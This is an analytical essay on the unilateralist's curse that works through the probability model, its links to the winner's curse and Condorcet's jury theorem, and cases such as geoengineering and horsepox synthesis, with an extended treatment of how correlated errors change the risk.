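# The Unilateralist's Curse When Judgements Are Not Independent or Equally Reliable

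## The basic model and what it assumes

The unilateralist's curse arises when any one of several people, organisations or governments can launch an action that affects everyone. If each follows their own judgement of whether the action would do good, harmful actions go ahead too often. Separate, differing judgements are enough to cause this, even if nobody is selfish or careless. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas named the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), a working paper of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The journal version, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), opens with three hypothetical cases, one of them about the climate.

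Suppose that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could lower the earth's temperature by releasing sulphate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Each nation decides separately. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the global average temperature drops by almost one degree. The twentieth nation may have been right, but the most enthusiastic government determined the outcome, and would have done so whatever the other nineteen had concluded. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, adds that most cities could probably afford such a project, and that with so many able actors someone would almost certainly start one, even if most of the world thought it a terrible idea.

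An initiative is an action that affects everyone and that one actor can launch. In a unilateralist situation, each member of a group can launch, or block, an initiative whatever the others want. We start with the launching case because its arithmetic is easier to follow.

### Building the model

In the basic model, N actors are all considering the same initiative. Its true value, V*, is its net contribution to the common good, which may be positive or negative. None of the actors knows V*, so each forms an estimate equal to V* plus an error. The errors are random and independent, so knowing one actor's error doesn't help predict another's. They all come from one distribution, F, where F(d) is the probability that an error is no larger than d. Every actor is also "naive", a technical term meaning that they launch the initiative whenever their own estimate is above zero.

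If the initiative is harmful, with V* = −1, an actor will misjudge it as beneficial only if their error is larger than +1, because a smaller error leaves the estimate below zero. For any negative V*, the error has to exceed −V* (a positive number), which happens with probability 1 − F(−V*). The actor correctly holds back with probability F(−V*).

For the world to escape the harm, all N actors must hold back. Because the errors are independent, the probability that they all do is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The probability that at least one naive actor launches the harmful initiative is whatever remains:

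P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

The curse arises because the number of actors enters the model as an exponent. Each actor may be a decent judge, but safety requires all of them to judge correctly, which becomes less likely as their number grows.

Bostrom and colleagues apply the formula to errors that follow a normal bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of errors then fall between −1 and +1, so an initiative with V* = −1 is bad by roughly the size of a typical mistake. A single actor launches it 16% of the time. The probability that at least one of them launches it is 29% with two actors, 40% with three, 49.9% with four and 58% with five. For the twenty nations of the climate case it is 97%. Bostrom and colleagues write that the probability passes 50% at four actors. It actually does so at five, but the difference does not affect their argument.

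The unit of value is arbitrary. For a given number of actors, the probability of a launch depends only on the ratio of the harm to the spread of the errors, so it is the same for an initiative worth −10 judged with a spread of 10 as for one worth −1 judged with a spread of 1. With five actors and a spread of 1, the probability is 84% at V* = −0.5, but only 11% at −2 and below 1% at −3. The expected result for the group is V* multiplied by P. It is worst close to V* = −1, where five naive actors lose 0.58 on average, because milder initiatives do less harm and actors rarely mistake worse ones for good ones. The low probabilities for very harmful initiatives depend on the spread staying at 1. Armstrong observes that there is little data on small chances of extreme harm, so different actors reach very different views. If the spread grows to 3 along with the harm, the probability of launching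 the initiative worth −3 rises to 58%.

If V* = +1, the group misses out only when every actor wrongly rejects the initiative, which happens about once in 10,000 times with five actors. A lone decision-maker would wrongly reject it 16% of the time. Whether this benefit of spreading the power to launch outweighs the added risk of harmful launches depends on the mix of proposals. Suppose half are worth +1 and half −1. A single naive actor with sole power to launch gains the group 0.34 per proposal on average, while five naive actors who each hold that power gain it 0.21. Among the initiatives that go ahead, 16% are harmful in the first arrangement and 37% in the second. These last two percentages are easy to confuse with P, which is the chance that a harmful initiative gets launched.

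As N grows, P approaches 1. Bostrom and colleagues prove this in an endnote to the working paper. If F(−V*) is less than 1, its Nth power approaches zero as N grows. The only exception arises when errors have an upper limit and the initiative's harm exceeds that limit. Suppose no estimate can be off by more than 2. An initiative worth −2.5 will then never look good to anyone, so nobody will launch it, however many actors there are. But if the initiative is worth −1.9 and errors are spread evenly between −2 and +2, each actor has a 2.5% probability of launching it, and the probability that at least one of a hundred actors does so is 92%.

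P tends to 1 as N grows, but it can rise slowly. If errors are normal with standard deviation 1, it takes 31 actors before an initiative worth −2 is more likely than not to be launched, and 514 actors for one worth −3. Estimating the risk therefore requires some idea of the harm and the size of the errors, as well as the number of people able to act.

The errors in the model are symmetric around zero, so the curse does not come from wishful thinking. Optimism would make harmful initiatives go ahead even more often, but that is a separate problem which a lone actor would also have. Pessimism can offset the curse up to a point, but adding actors keeps raising the probability of a launch as long as an occasional estimate can land far enough above the truth. The curse is worse when an initiative is irreversible, but it also applies to reversible ones. Undoing a mistake still wastes resources,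 and Bostrom and colleagues mention that actors might get into a wasteful cycle of reversing one another.

### The highest estimate and the majority

Bidders at auctions had the same problem earlier. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) traces the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who wrote in 1971 about disappointing returns on drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico. Suppose a tract of seabed is worth the same to every company, and the companies' experts estimate its value correctly on average. Some will still guess too high and others too low, and the company whose experts guessed highest will tend to win. As a book excerpt in Fortune (2025) explains, a company therefore wins the auctions where its geologists were unusually hopeful, rather than a random sample of the auctions it enters. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson reproduced the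 effect with business students in Boston, in 48 sealed-bid auctions for jars of coins and similar objects, each jar worth $8. The students' guesses averaged only $5.13 but the average winning bid was $10.01, which shows that a group can be too pessimistic on average and still leave the decision to a member who is too optimistic.

Thaler distinguishes two ways in which a winner may be cursed: they may lose money outright, or merely gain less than they expected. The same distinction applies to initiatives. With several actors, the highest estimate will usually be above the true value, but it does damage only when the true value is negative and the estimate is positive. An actor who launches a good initiative expecting it to be even better harms nobody. Unlike a bidder, who loses their own money by overestimating, an actor who overestimates an initiative imposes the result on everyone, despite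 good intentions.

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, concerns the same sort of group, but one that decides by majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its conditions. The members choose between two options, one of which is correct, and each member is right with the same probability, greater than one half, independently of the others. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and tends to 1. Bostrom and colleagues call the curse, in a sense, the obverse of this theorem. They describe the theorem in terms of the group's average estimate, whereas Condorcet's result is about votes, but either version serves their purpose. In the example with V* = −1, a majority of five naive actors wrongly favours the initiative 3.1% of the time, and the average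 of their five estimates is wrongly positive 1.3% of the time.

The table below applies both ideas to that example. The second column assumes a "one-is-enough" rule, under which a single yes launches the initiative.

| Number of actors | Harmful launch, one-is-enough rule | Harmful launch, majority rule | Average error of the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0 |
| 3 | 40.4% | 6.8% | +0.85 |
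| 5 | 57.8% | 3.1% | +1.16 |
| 11 | 85.0% | 0.4% | +1.59 |
| 21 | 97.3% | 0.01% | +1.89 |

Each row applies both rules to the same people with the same estimates. Adding judges makes the group safer under majority vote, because the outcome depends on the estimates in the middle, and more dangerous under the one-is-enough rule, because the outcome depends only on the highest estimate. Both columns also depend heavily on the assumption that the judgements are independent. Without it, the second column overstates the risk and the third understates it.

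### When one actor can block

When a group can act only if every member agrees, any one member can block a good initiative. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which Hel, the goddess of the underworld, promised to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. Everything did except one giantess, so Baldr stayed in the underworld. They also mention committees that need every member present, treaties that take effect only after every signatory ratifies them, and the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

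The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed. Suppose five members, each with a veto, judge a resolution worth +1 with independent normal errors of spread 1. Each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, so the chance that at least one of them blocks it is 58%. A resolution worth −1 gets through only about once in 10,000 times. Armstrong notes that where any actor could block a project, each should raise their estimate of its benefit, just as potential launchers should lower theirs. The Security Council fits the model imperfectly, since vetoes often serve national interests. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest only that some vetoes reflect honest differences about the common good. They cite a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, which the United States vetoed in 2011, saying it would impede peace talks.

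### What the model takes for granted

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge the limits of these conditions in the endnotes to the working paper, where they write that real actors are likely to have different priors (the beliefs they held before seeing any evidence) and non-independent information, and to be unsure how many other actors there are. The remark is about a more refined calculation, in which actors adjust for the curse, but it applies just as well to the simple formula. They say that including these complications would require "a far more complex model that needs several priors", which they did not build.

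Independence is probably the assumption that affects the result most. If all five actors made exactly the same error, they would be no more dangerous than one, and the 58% would fall to 16%. The risk in real groups usually lies between those figures. People's errors can be correlated even if they never talk to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, concepts and methods among the common causes that make separate judgements right or wrong together.

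The model also uses a single distribution F for everyone, so all actors are equally reliable. Auction theory gives some reason to expect that dropping this assumption will matter. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020), a background paper for that year's economics prize, the laureate Robert Wilson showed that the winner's curse becomes a bigger problem when some bidders have better information than others. Less informed bidders should then bid even lower or stay out of the auction.

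The model also assumes that the proposer (the actor who wants to launch the initiative) differs from the others only in having drawn a larger error. Wanting to act therefore tells us nothing in the model about how good a judge someone is, though in practice it may tell us a good deal. The proposer might be the one person who has studied the question for years, in which case the others' reluctance is weaker evidence than it looks, or might be someone who likes every plan they come across.

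The model also assumes that actors go ahead whenever their own estimate is above zero. These naive actors take their estimate at face value and don't consider what they could infer from the fact that nobody else has acted. Thaler points out that the winner's curse cannot occur if all bidders are rational, because rational bidders allow for it in advance. Actors in a unilateralist situation could likewise require an estimate well above zero before acting alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a principle of conformity, which asks actors to act alone less often, by enough to remove the curse. The 58% therefore applies to five people who either have never heard of the problem or ignore it.

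Last, the model assumes that all the actors want the same thing. There is one V*, which does not depend on who launches the initiative, and the actors disagree only about the facts of the case or their consequences. Bostrom and colleagues make this assumption explicit in the game-theory part of the working paper, where they give every agent the same utility function, meaning that all agents rank and weight outcomes identically. Without a shared goal, it is unclear what would count as an error. For example, two governments could agree on every forecast of an aerosol programme's effects and still disagree about launching it if one cared less about lost rainfall abroad.

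## How to tell whether a real case fits the model

The model of the unilateralist's curse covers only actors who share a goal and disagree about the facts, but people use the name for almost any case in which someone went ahead against the wishes of others. Five questions help to tell whether a real case fits the model. If the answer to either of the first two is "no", the model does not apply.

It helps to define the initiative precisely first. Gene drives, which make nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit an altered gene, involve at least two initiatives. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish releasing an altered organism from publishing how to make one. The people who could do one may not be the people who could do the other, so the answers below may differ for each.

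### The checks in order

**Is one actor enough?** A plan that needs a funder, a licence or a publisher also depends on somebody else's judgement. Suppose each of the five naive actors in the earlier example needs approval from a separate gatekeeper, who judges independently and as reliably as the actors do. The probability that an initiative worth −1 goes ahead falls from 58% to 12%. If each actor can approach three gatekeepers and needs only one yes, the probability rises to 28%. Gatekeepers therefore protect a group much less when an actor who is refused can try another gatekeeper.

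**Do the actors disagree about facts?** If the proposer would still go ahead after accepting every forecast the others make, the disagreement is about values or interests, and correcting errors will not settle it. Bostrom and colleagues note that a self-interested actor can harm the common good either by pursuing a real private gain at others' expense or by overestimating the private gain. Only the second involves a misjudgement. Motives are usually mixed, so the answer will often be a matter of degree.

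**How many could act?** The count should include those who considered the initiative and dropped it. People who could have acted but chose not to acquire the means are easy to miss. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some actors may be unable to act only because they once judged the initiative a bad idea and stopped preparing for it. If we leave them out, those who remain will look more favourable to the initiative than the original group was.

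**Why did the others hold back?** They may have judged the initiative harmful, but they may also have found it too expensive, illegal or uninteresting. Suppose twenty laboratories could run an experiment worth −1, but seventeen never think about it. Only three judge it, so the chance of a harmful launch is 40%, compared with 97% if all twenty had judged it. It would also be a mistake for a proposer to count the silence of the other nineteen as nineteen votes against. Someone who holds back because the initiative is illegal might even think it a good one.

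**Can the action be undone?** Reversible mistakes usually do less harm, but it also matters who can reverse them, because the person who took an action may be able to stop it at any time when no one else can.

Bostrom and colleagues raise two of these questions about Galileo, one of their own examples. They concede that it is unclear whether many others could have done what he did, and that some of the people involved may not have been pursuing the common good.

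### When the actors want different things

In climate engineering, a favourite example of the curse, a single nation could impose too much cooling on the world without anyone misjudging anything. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, calls this the "free-driver" problem. In the free-rider problem, cutting emissions is expensive, so each nation prefers to leave it to others and the world does too little. Putting reflective particles in the stratosphere is cheap, perhaps eight billion dollars a year, so any determined country with a medium-sized economy could do it if nobody stopped it.

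In Weitzman's model, each nation prefers a certain amount of cooling, depending on how climate change affects it. Bangladesh might fear flooding, and India might fear for its harvests. Any nation can add cooling particles at no cost to itself, and nobody can remove them. The world therefore ends up with the highest amount of cooling that any nation wants, and every other nation gets more than it would have chosen.

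Weitzman finds the best amount by assuming that a person loses λ for each unit above their preferred level and 1 − λ for each unit below it. He takes λ to be more than one half because he thinks too much is probably more dangerous than too little. Let S be the share of the world's people who want the current amount or less. One more unit increases each of these people's losses by λ and reduces each other person's loss by 1 − λ. The unit is worth adding as long as λS < (1 − λ)(1 − S), which simplifies to S < 1 − λ.

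Weitzman proves that a voting rule in which an increase needs at least a share λ of the votes, and a decrease only 1 − λ, leads to the same amount. He suggests λ = 3/4, so that a unit too much counts three times as heavily as a unit too little. Raising the level would then take three quarters of the votes, and lowering it would take one quarter. Each country's votes would be in proportion to its population.

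Suppose five equally populous nations want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 units of cooling. Without a rule, the world gets 10. Under Weitzman's rule it gets 1, because four nations (80%) support moving from 0 to 1 but only three (60%) support moving from 1 to 2. A proposal to go back to 0 would fail because only one nation (20%) would support it. The losses of one citizen from each nation add up to 25.5 at 10 units, 3.75 at 1 unit and 4 with no cooling. A simple majority would choose 2 units, where the total loss is 4.5.

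In Weitzman's model, the nation that wants 10 units has made no error. It would learn nothing about its own needs from finding out that the others want less, so asking it to distrust its estimate would not help. In the curse, the reluctance of other well-informed actors is evidence that the proposer has misjudged. A vote can help in both situations, by pooling evidence in the curse and by balancing gains against losses in Weitzman's model. A real dispute over aerosols would probably involve both problems, since the effects on regional weather are both uncertain and unequal.

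Weitzman calls the proposal almost surely naive. There are few precedents for binding international votes, and he chose the three-quarters threshold "somewhat arbitrarily". A more cautious person might prefer four fifths, and a less cautious one two thirds. The proof also requires everyone to have the same λ, which he describes as a very strong assumption. A low-lying country facing flooding, for example, may well fear too little cooling more than too much.

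### Rabbits, a magazine and a physicist

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, had a dozen or two European rabbits brought from England to Australia. According to a 2007 National Geographic article that Bostrom and colleagues cite, he said that a few rabbits "could do little harm" and would provide some hunting. The rabbits multiplied enormously and destroyed large areas of farmland. One person was clearly enough to cause this, the result was practically irreversible, and Austin seems to have misjudged the facts, although he also wanted the hunting for himself.

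The evidence about everyone else is much weaker. Bostrom and colleagues say that many people could have introduced rabbits, but they name nobody who considered it and refused because of the danger. Settlers had been bringing rabbits to Australia since 1788, mostly without lasting consequences. If most landowners in 1859 shared Austin's view, he was not unusually optimistic, and a majority vote among them would have approved the rabbits. In that case the disaster came from shared ignorance, which the curse does not explain.

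The Progressive, an American magazine, published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in 1979. Bostrom and colleagues report that probably only four governments had known it, and that each had decided not to reveal it. Those decisions are better evidence of restraint, but governments keep weapons secrets for their own advantage, whether or not publication would harm the world. The American government is known to have opposed publication because it went to court to stop the article. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material.

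The magazine's staff had pieced the mechanism together from outside the four governments, so the relevant group included anyone else who could have done the same. Nobody knows how many such people there were or how many kept quiet. The staff's disagreement with the government was at least partly about values. They accepted that the article might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to get the bomb, but thought it more important to end the secrecy that kept nuclear policy away from public scrutiny. They might have published even if they had agreed with the government's forecasts. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publication did more harm than good.

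The physicist Joseph Rotblat's motives fit the model more closely. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind, fearing that Germany was working on a bomb, and confided in colleagues. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the likelihood that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Both mistakes made disclosure look better than it was, which is the kind of error the model describes.

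Rotblat correctly assumed that physicists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, so it is well established that several people could have spoken. Bostrom and colleagues call it plausible that others kept quiet because they feared the consequences, but this is a guess. Their claim that Rotblat "unilaterally triggered" the British bomb project probably overstates his role. Historians usually credit a 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two other physicists in Britain. If they would have written it anyway, the outcome did not depend on Rotblat's choice.

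### The horsepox synthesis

In 2016, a team led by the virologist David Evans at the University of Alberta made horsepox virus (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2018). The pharmaceutical company Tonix paid for the work, hoping for a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and critics feared that publishing the work would make smallpox easier to recreate. In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) asks whether this was a case of the curse. He imagines one scientist in a hundred pursuing research that ought to be left alone. If a hundred scientists each had an independent 1% chance of making that mistake, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them would make it.

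Evans's team consulted others before publishing. In their defence of the work, *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) write that they told the World Health Organization of their research interests, obtained their institution's approvals and a legal review, and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper. Publication needed only one journal's acceptance, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that two journals rejected the paper before a third accepted it. Journals reject papers for many ordinary reasons, so unless the editors were worried about the risk, the two rejections are not evidence that others judged publication harmful.

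The number of people who could have done the work is hard to estimate. Noyce and Evans stress that it takes advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have, which suggests a small group. But they also argue that their paper reveals little because the world has many talented scientists who don't need instructions, which suggests a larger one. Either way, the group is probably growing, since by their figures the cost of gene synthesis fell about 250-fold in ten years.

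Nothing in these accounts shows that another laboratory considered making horsepox and decided it was too dangerous. It is at least as likely that other laboratories were not interested. Noyce and Evans acknowledge that there is no consensus on whether the world needs another smallpox vaccine. Anyone who knew that a natural sample of horsepox existed also had less reason to make the virus. Michigan Public (2018) reports that Seth Lederman, the company executive who wanted the virus, said he would not have wanted it synthesised had he known about the sample. If so, telling him about it might have prevented the project without any argument about risk.

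Experts disagreed afterwards in a set of opinion pieces that Coyne (2018) introduced in *Horsepox*. Thiel (2018), who had handled the paper as its academic editor, concluded in *Synthetic viruses* that publication made no major difference to the likelihood of smallpox returning. Inglesby (2018) thought, in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, that it lowered the technical hurdles and that the benefits did not justify the risks. This is largely a disagreement about facts, as the model requires. But most of these judgements came after the work was done, and we cannot infer from them what other capable laboratories had thought beforehand.

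Commercial interests make it harder to tell whether the horsepox case fits the model. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific basis for the vaccine weak and the business case even weaker. Noyce and Evans mention that synthesis offered "commercial freedom to operate", which benefits a company rather than the public. Tonix may have honestly overestimated the vaccine's value to everyone, or it may have cared more about its own prospects. The case does fit the model in that people disagreed and nobody can withdraw a published method, but the group of silent refusers Lewis describes remains an assumption.

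### Private aerosol ventures

Private companies are also involved in the climate case. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, has released balloons carrying small amounts of sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to fund the launches. Stardust, an Israeli-American company developing its own reflective particles, announced in October 2025 that it had raised $60 million. It has said that it would deploy the particles only for governments.

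As of late 2025, neither company came close to passing the first check. Stardust's $60 million is less than 1% of the $8 billion a year that Weitzman gives as a rough cost of offsetting the warming projected for this century. Make Sunsets' balloons are far too small to affect the climate. One company alone can still run an unwelcome experiment, or create a market that makes later deployment more likely. Those are separate initiatives, and their value differs from that of cooling the planet. If Stardust keeps its promise, a government would still have to agree before any large release.

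Both companies also stand to earn money from going ahead, so their enthusiasm may not reflect an honest estimate of the common good. One documented judgement on the other side is Mexico's announcement in January 2023, after Make Sunsets had launched balloons there, that it would ban such experiments. Other governments' inaction is much harder to interpret, because they may think aerosols harmful, fear their neighbours' reaction, or have given the idea little thought.

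Whether an action is reversible depends on what one wants to reverse. Weitzman notes that after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the planet cooled by about half a degree for a year or two and then returned to its earlier temperature. Whoever runs an aerosol programme could therefore end most of the cooling by stopping. Other countries could not easily cancel the cooling while the programme continued, so Weitzman treats it as irreversible for them.

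### Why the cases give no failure rate

Discussions of the curse reuse the same few examples. The entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists leaks about weapons technologies, national geoengineering and the Australian rabbits. The geoengineering example has not happened yet, and the others became well known because somebody acted and the result was bad or controversial. A writer looking for illustrations of the curse has little reason to pick a successful initiative that one person launched against general advice.

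People can also remember successes more readily than failures. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that celebrated acts of defiance, such as the leak of the Pentagon Papers, may stand out because successes were more extreme than failures, even if they were rarer. We cannot assume that the two distortions cancel out. Results are also imperfect evidence of whether a decision was good, since a reasonable gamble can fail and a reckless one can succeed.

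Restraint is even harder to study. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) discusses an Australian team that in 2001 published an experiment in which a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. At the time, stories circulated about other researchers who had obtained surprising and potentially hazardous results, thrown out their virus stocks and published nothing. If the stories are true, anyone applying the model would need to count these researchers among those who held back, but they left no papers to count.

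In the example with five naive actors and an initiative worth −1, someone launches it 58% of the time and nobody does the other 42%. A historian who knew only about the launches would see a harmful result every time and could not work out the 58% launch rate from them. Estimating that rate would require a record of the proposals people considered and abandoned, with their reasons, written before anyone knew the outcome.

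## Estimating how far the actors' errors are independent

Two governments that rely on the same climate model will both be wrong if that model is wrong. The basic model of the unilateralist's curse leaves out such shared errors, but real actors read the same papers, studied in the same departments and talk to one another. Anyone applying the basic model therefore needs a rough estimate of how much of each actor's error the whole group shares.

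### Splitting each error in two

Suppose each actor's error is the sum of a shared part, identical for everyone, and a private part, independent of everyone else's. If the shared part has spread s and the private part has spread t, the total spread is √(s² + t²) and the error correlation is

ρ = s² / (s² + t²)

For example, a climate model that all the governments use might shift all their estimates by about 3, while each government's own judgement adds a separate error of about 4. The typical total error is then about 5, and ρ is 9/25, or 0.36.

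To compare groups with different correlations, we can hold each actor's total spread at 1 and vary only the mixture. The error of actor i is then

Eᵢ = √ρ · S + √(1 − ρ) · Tᵢ

where S is common to all the actors, each Tᵢ belongs to one of them, and all are independent normal variables with mean 0 and spread 1.

If we knew S, the actors would be independent again, because only their private parts would still vary. An actor holds back from a harmful initiative when Eᵢ is below −V*. For a given value s of the shared part, this has probability Φ((−V* − √ρ·s)/√(1 − ρ)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. All N actors hold back with that probability raised to the power N. Since we don't know S, we average over its possible values, weighting each by the height φ(s) of the bell curve. The probability that at least one naive actor launches the initiative is

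P = 1 − ∫ φ(s) · Φ((−V* − √ρ·s)/√(1 − ρ))^N ds

With five actors, V* = −1 and ρ = 0.5, each actor has an 8% chance of launching if S is 0, and the chance that at least one launches is 34%. If S is +1, which raises every estimate by 0.71, those figures rise to 34% and 87%. If S is −1, they fall to 0.8% and 4%. Averaged over all values of S, the chance that at least one actor launches is 41%. The same method gives the probability that a majority wrongly approves, if we replace the Nth power with the chance that at least three of the five err.

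| Error correlation ρ | At least one of five launches | Majority of five wrongly approves | Average error of the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 3.1% | +1.16 |
| 0.25 | 49.5% | 7.1% | +1.01 |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 10.6% | +0.82 |
| 0.75 | 32.5% | 13.5% | +0.58 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0 |

For correlations between 0 and 1, the curse is worst and voting helps most when the actors' errors are independent (ρ = 0). When ρ = 1, it makes no difference whether the five actors vote or act alone.

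Raising the correlation ρ from 0 to 0.25 more than doubles the majority's error rate but leaves the chance that at least one actor launches at about one half. Even at ρ = 0.9, that chance is about 26%, compared with 16% for a single actor. A moderate correlation therefore removes much of the benefit of a vote while giving little protection against the most enthusiastic actor.

The contrast is sharper in larger groups. For the twenty nations of the climate case, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the probability of a harmful launch from 97% to 65%. With a hundred actors and the same correlation, the probability rises to 84%, and it approaches 1 as the group grows, because someone's private error will eventually be large enough to outweigh any shared pessimism. A majority vote at this correlation wrongly approves at least 7.9% of the time, however many people vote, because extra votes cancel only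 the private errors.

### When correlation lowers the risk

An inequality that the mathematician David Slepian published in 1962 shows that the fall in the second column is not specific to this example. It compares two groups of jointly normal errors, where each error has the same mean and spread as its counterpart in the other group. If every pair of errors in the first group is at least as strongly correlated as the matching pair in the second, then the errors in the first group are at least as likely to all stay below any given limits. Here the limit is −V*, and everyone holds back if all the errors stay below it. Raising the correlation between any two actors' errors can therefore never make a harmful launch more likely. This holds even if the correlation differs between pairs and the spread differs between actors, as long as each actor's spread stays fixed while the correlation changes.

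That condition often fails in practice. Suppose five actors with independent errors of spread 1 judge an initiative worth −2. The probability that at least one of them launches it is 11%. Now suppose they all read the same unreliable report, which adds a shared error of spread 1 to their private ones. The error correlation rises from 0 to 0.5, but each actor's total spread rises from 1 to 1.41, and the probability of a launch more than doubles to 24%. Correlation makes the group safer if the shared error replaces private error, as in the table, but not necessarily if it is added to it.

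### How many judges a correlated group is worth

People who combine expert opinions often convert a correlated group into an equivalent number of independent judges. The psychologists Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, take the formula from a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler. If N estimates each have spread σ and every pair has error correlation ρ, their average has variance σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. The average of n independent estimates has variance σ²/n. The two are equal when

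n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Five judges with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones. Adding more judges helps very little, because the equivalent number of independent judges, n, can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

Putting this number into the formula for the curse would understate the risk. With 1.67 independent actors, the probability of a harmful launch at V* = −1 would be 25%, but with the five correlated actors it is 41%, about the same as with 3.1 independent ones. Averaging cancels private errors but leaves the shared one, so adding actors soon does little to improve the average. A launch depends instead on the highest estimate, which usually comes from the actor with the largest private error, and that error is not averaged out.

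We also cannot replace five with 3.1 in every case. For an initiative worth −2, the same five actors launch 8.4% of the time, as often as 3.8 independent ones. When errors are normally distributed, several people seldom make very large errors at once unless ρ is close to 1. As the harm increases, the group therefore behaves more like a set of independent actors, and the correlation gives less protection when it would be most valuable.

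### Correlated votes

*Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2013) calls the premises of Condorcet's jury theorem implausible when people apply its basic form naively. In *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (1992), Krishna Ladha examined how much correlation between votes the theorem can tolerate. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski 2008) summarises Ladha's result as showing that Condorcet's conclusions hold if the average correlation stays below an upper limit, which becomes stricter as the group grows.

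Bostrom and colleagues cite Ladha for the claim that a certain level of correlation does not reduce the performance of majority voting. Kaniovski's account supports the weaker claim that positive correlation makes the majority less accurate, but a majority still beats a single voter when the correlation is below the limit. In the table, for instance, five actors with ρ = 0.75 do only 2.4 percentage points better by voting than one actor would alone.

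The second half of Condorcet's theorem, that a large enough group is almost certain to be right, requires the correlation between voters to weaken as the group grows. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, shows that a suitably chosen voting rule still reaches the correct answer in the limit if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows. This could happen in a large country where people mostly influence their neighbours, but not in a group whose members all depend on one report, because each new member depends on it too.

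Ladha's limit applies to correlations between votes, which are usually weaker than correlations between the estimates behind them, because a vote reflects only whether an error was large enough to change it. With V* = −1, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in two numerical estimates becomes a correlation of 0.28 between the resulting yes-or-no votes.

Kaniovski also points out that knowing each voter's accuracy and the correlation between each pair is not enough to determine how a group of three or more will behave. For example, if five voters are each right 84% of the time and any two votes have a correlation of 0.28, the shared-error model predicts that at least one voter errs 41% of the time and a majority errs 11% of the time. A formula Kaniovski studies, which assumes no dependence beyond the pairs, gives 36% and 13% for the same voters. He also finds a family of distributions in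 which correlation has no effect on how often the majority errs, although for these five voters it allows correlations only up to about 0.08. The percentages in the table therefore show the direction and rough size of the effect, but a real group with the same ρ could differ by several points.

### Correlation and shared bias

Correlated errors have different effects from a shared bias, though people may call a group's errors "correlated" when they mean that everyone in it is too optimistic. In the shared-error model, the common part of the error raises everyone's estimate on some occasions and lowers it on others, averaging zero over many decisions, whereas a shared bias shifts the estimates in the same direction every time.

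Suppose all five actors overrate every initiative by 0.5, and their errors are otherwise independent. An initiative worth −1 then looks to them like one worth −0.5. This bias raises the chance that at least one of them launches it from 58% to 84%, and the chance that a majority approves it from 3% to 17%. Correlation, by contrast, lowers the first chance and raises the second.

Nobody could tell a shared bias from a shared random error by looking at one decision, since either can make everyone's estimate too high. A record of many past decisions would help, because bias would show up as an average error above zero, which the actors could subtract from their next estimates. They can't do that with a shared error that is as likely to be negative as positive. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a majority vote will tend to reduce bias if individual biases are at least partly independent, since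 one member's optimism can then offset another's pessimism. If every member has the same bias, voting doesn't reduce it.

### Where the dependence comes from

Common data is probably the most important source of dependence. Broomell and Budescu model an expert's judgement as a weighted average of "cues", such as medical test results or economic indicators, plus some random noise. If two experts use the same cues with the same weights, their judgements differ only because of the noise. When the noise has one ninth of the variance of the weighted average, their judgements correlate at 0.9.

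Two experts with different evidence are not independent if the pieces of evidence are related. If each relies on only one cue, and their cues are different but correlate at 0.5, their judgements correlate at 0.45. Broomell and Budescu found that, over most of the range they consider realistic, correlation between cues affects agreement between experts more than similarity in how the experts weigh the cues. They also simulated thousands of experts who had the same eight cues but followed different weighting rules, and the choice of rule made little difference. This suggests that a proposer who wants an independent opinion would gain more from someone with separate measurements than from someone of a rival school who has read the same reports.

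Common training affects which facts people look for and how they interpret them. Broomell and Budescu's model represents the effect on interpretation through the weights experts give to cues, and this effect is fairly small in the model. But every expert in the model has access to every cue, so it can't represent a danger that nobody in the group has learned to look for, as may have been the case with the Australian rabbits.

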